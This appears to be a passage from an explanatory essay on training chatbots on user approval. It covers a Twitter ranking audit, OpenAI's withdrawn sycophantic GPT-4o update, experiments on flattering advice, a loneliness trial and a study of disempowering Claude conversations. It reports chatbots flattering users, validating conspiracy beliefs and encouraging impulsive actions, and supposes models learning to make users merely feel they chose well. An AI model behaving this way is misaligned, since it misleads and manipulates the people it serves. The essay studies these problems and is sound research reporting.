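| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |

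Participants wanted to see the political posts in their chronological timelines more than the ones Twitter's engagement ranking chose, by 0.18 standard deviations. If we score "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and the answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 (an invented figure), that difference equals about 7 in every 100 answers changing from yes to no. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the ranking that increased use also chose political posts that people wanted less.

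Across all posts, however, people slightly preferred the ones Twitter chose, and felt somewhat happier as well as angrier when reading them. The audit therefore doesn't support the claim that ranking by engagement generally gives people what they don't want.

Milli and colleagues also ranked posts by stated preference, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. For each person, they selected the ten posts out of about twenty that the person most wanted to see. These posts were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A system that gave people the political posts they asked for might therefore show them less disagreement. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, they largely avoided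 this side effect. A site with millions of posts to choose from, rather than about twenty per person, might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

The audit measured reactions to single posts, which may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on people's feelings towards the other party over periods of up to three months. Those experiments could not detect a slower effect, in which writers learn to produce whatever the ranking rewards. The audit's participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

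### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Chatbot companies can collect approval more directly than a site that counts clicks, because users can mark a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, partly on these marks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, describes what happened. Sycophancy here means agreeing with people or endorsing their plans without good reason.

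OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

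OpenAI initially said that the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might have caused the sycophancy. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

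Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a comparison trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would in future treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when comparison trials look good.

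The comparison trial was a poor check on this kind of error because it measured approval, which the company had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in it. People noticed the flattery within days partly because they could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. A company that made its model slightly more flattering with each update might never get such a clear warning.

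Anderson and colleagues note that people objected when ChatGPT was too affirming, and again when a later model seemed cold.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattery in advice about personal conflicts affects people's later decisions, which OpenAI's account does not show. Across two experiments, they randomly assigned 1,604 people to sycophantic or non-sycophantic advice. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

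People who received sycophantic advice about a conflict were less willing to take steps to repair it and more convinced that they were right. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects were not limited to people who seemed especially vulnerable or knew little about technology. If a company had asked these participants which model they preferred, their answers would have favoured the sycophantic one.

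Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the replies and found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. The analysis was exploratory, so it suggests a mechanism but doesn't establish one.

Random assignment makes it likely that the style of advice caused the differences. But willingness to repair a conflict, measured just after a conversation, may not lead to an apology or save a friendship. Some people are also right not to make up, for example with someone who mistreats them. A stronger test would follow both groups for several weeks and ask the other people involved too.

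Longer studies have since begun to appear. A 2026 paper by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reports that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time, according to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a review by Google researchers (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026).

### Four weeks of talking to a chatbot

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a longer trial to find out how chatbot use affects loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal ones or a free choice of topic. This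 made nine groups of about 109 people.

The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that the team registered its questions in advance and paid participants $100. The team used standard questionnaires to measure loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, and also measured how much participants socialised with other people.

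Voice chatbots seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence, compared with letting people choose any topic. A company training a chatbot for welfare would therefore judge personal conversations differently depending on whether it measured loneliness or dependence, though both measures seem more meaningful than a thumbs up.

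People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these differences. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, long conversations may take time away from friends, or both. A trial that set different daily limits for different people could help separate these explanations. Everyone in the original study used a chatbot, so the study also cannot show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

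Other evidence is mixed. Denton and colleagues cite research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and studies that link sustained use to dependence and withdrawal from other people. According to a 2026 study of Claude conversations, two other randomised trials, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Luettgau's team also found that people readily followed the personal advice they received.

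### Signs of harm in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They studied 1.5 million conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. About 60 per cent of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

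Sharma and colleagues call someone disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly looked for conversations with the potential to cause one of three problems:

- **Distorted beliefs.** For example, the chatbot confirms a user's suspicion that the government is plotting against them.
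- **Distorted value judgements.** A user asks the chatbot to decide whether they are a good person or whether their partner is toxic, and accepts the verdict.
- **Distorted actions.** A user asks what to say to a romantic partner at every step and sends the chatbot's words unchanged.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each problem in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. When Opus rated the potential as moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the problem had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

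On a test set, over 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of the human labels. This is a loose standard, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The first filter kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two problems was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for at least one problem appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that actions had in 0.018 per cent. They found no cases in which value judgements had. They think these figures are probably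 too low, since people who are harmed may not notice or return to say so.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. These did include some cases of distorted value judgements. The researchers compared the share of thumbs up in such conversations with the share across all rated conversations.

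| Problem | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Distorted value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Distorted actions | Above average | Well below average |

The high ratings for conversations with distorted beliefs make sense if people did not know their beliefs were false, since someone who thinks a chatbot has uncovered a plot against them would probably find it helpful. Some believed in elaborate conspiracies and took serious steps, such as ending relationships, and most of them expressed continued belief instead of regret.

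The low ratings in the other two rows do not show that people usually notice when their judgements or actions have gone wrong. The researchers often identified these cases by looking for regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. Suppose 100 users send a message that goes against their values. Eighty never realise it, and 70 of them press thumbs up. Twenty regret it and say so, and 5 of them press thumbs up. A classifier that detects only the users who express regret will find a thumbs-up rate of 25 per cent, although the rate for all 100 is 75 per cent. Users could rate the unnoticed cases as highly as the distorted beliefs, and a company would not be able to detect those cases from its ratings.

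A more basic limitation is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who ask for help with a break-up may give generous ratings whatever the chatbot does. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across all subject areas, so the topic is less likely to explain the result. But within a topic, people who want to hand over a decision may still differ from people who don't. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues did compare different replies to requests for advice about conflicts, and the flattering replies got better ratings.

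Potential for harm also doesn't show that harm occurred. Patients, for example, let doctors control much of their treatment and what they are told about it, and often benefit. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

They also tested whether preference models, which companies use to score replies, favour disempowering replies as users apparently do. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best. Choosing from more replies selects more strongly for whatever the preference model scores highly, but it did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The model did not favour disempowerment as strongly as users' ratings might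 suggest, but it did not reliably discourage it either. The grader that judged the replies was noisy, and sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference between them.

### Training on what happens later

Anderson and colleagues propose changing what developers train for. In their well-being mode, users could agree to answer questions days or weeks after a conversation, for example about regret or progress towards a goal. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after checking that they were valid. Developers could also use established questionnaires, such as Diener's life satisfaction scale.

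One example is a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true. If the chatbot repeats it for weeks, the user may put off looking honestly at the situation, but ratings of individual replies will not penalise the chatbot for this.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could help. The one requiring the fewest resources is a score for each reply based on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues found that this feature was less common in the flattering replies, which gives some reason to try it. The second signal, which would require more resources, is a model's prediction of the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third would require the most, and is a comparison of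 whole series of conversations by how they turned out.

The practical difficulty is connecting an outcome with its cause. If a better version of a chatbot raised life satisfaction by 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and people's answers had a standard deviation of 2, a trial would need about 25,000 people on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A large company could recruit that many and learn which version was better, but it would not learn which of thousands of replies to reward. Denton and colleagues add that researchers struggle to attribute later outcomes to a particular behaviour of the model because so much else happens in people's lives.

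A model that predicts outcomes would score every reply, but a chatbot trained on those scores could learn to produce conversations that look as if they will end well. Users' real answers are also imperfect, because a chatbot could reduce reported regret either by helping people choose better or by persuading them that they had chosen well, much as a recommender can score better by changing people's tastes. Follow-up questions about regret would miss most of the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who acted on false beliefs, because they had no regrets to report.

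Denton and colleagues describe how companies that run recommenders moved from targeting clicks and likes to targeting longer-term measures, mostly of continued use, such as whether people keep coming back. People return to things they value and also to things they can't stop using, so these measures often fail to address problems such as addiction.

Privacy is another objection, since following people's lives for weeks requires sensitive data. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little as possible, and only from volunteers. But volunteers may differ from other users, and people who are doing badly may be the least likely to answer. To correct for this, a company would need to know more about the people who declined.

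Better data does less to answer the charge of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and would have it explain its objections briefly. They admit that defaults and labels could still steer people. If a user asks on Sunday to be challenged and turns the setting off at midnight on Tuesday, the company also has to decide which choice to respect. Denton and colleagues point out that standards of well-being differ between cultures, and that what benefits one user may harm someone else. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the other person doesn't get to rate the chatbot's answer.

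Developers have begun to report measures other than approval. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. These tests check whether replies meet the company's guidelines but don't measure how users are doing weeks later.

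In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness and cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful to them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people said they were more likely to come back after receiving flattering advice.
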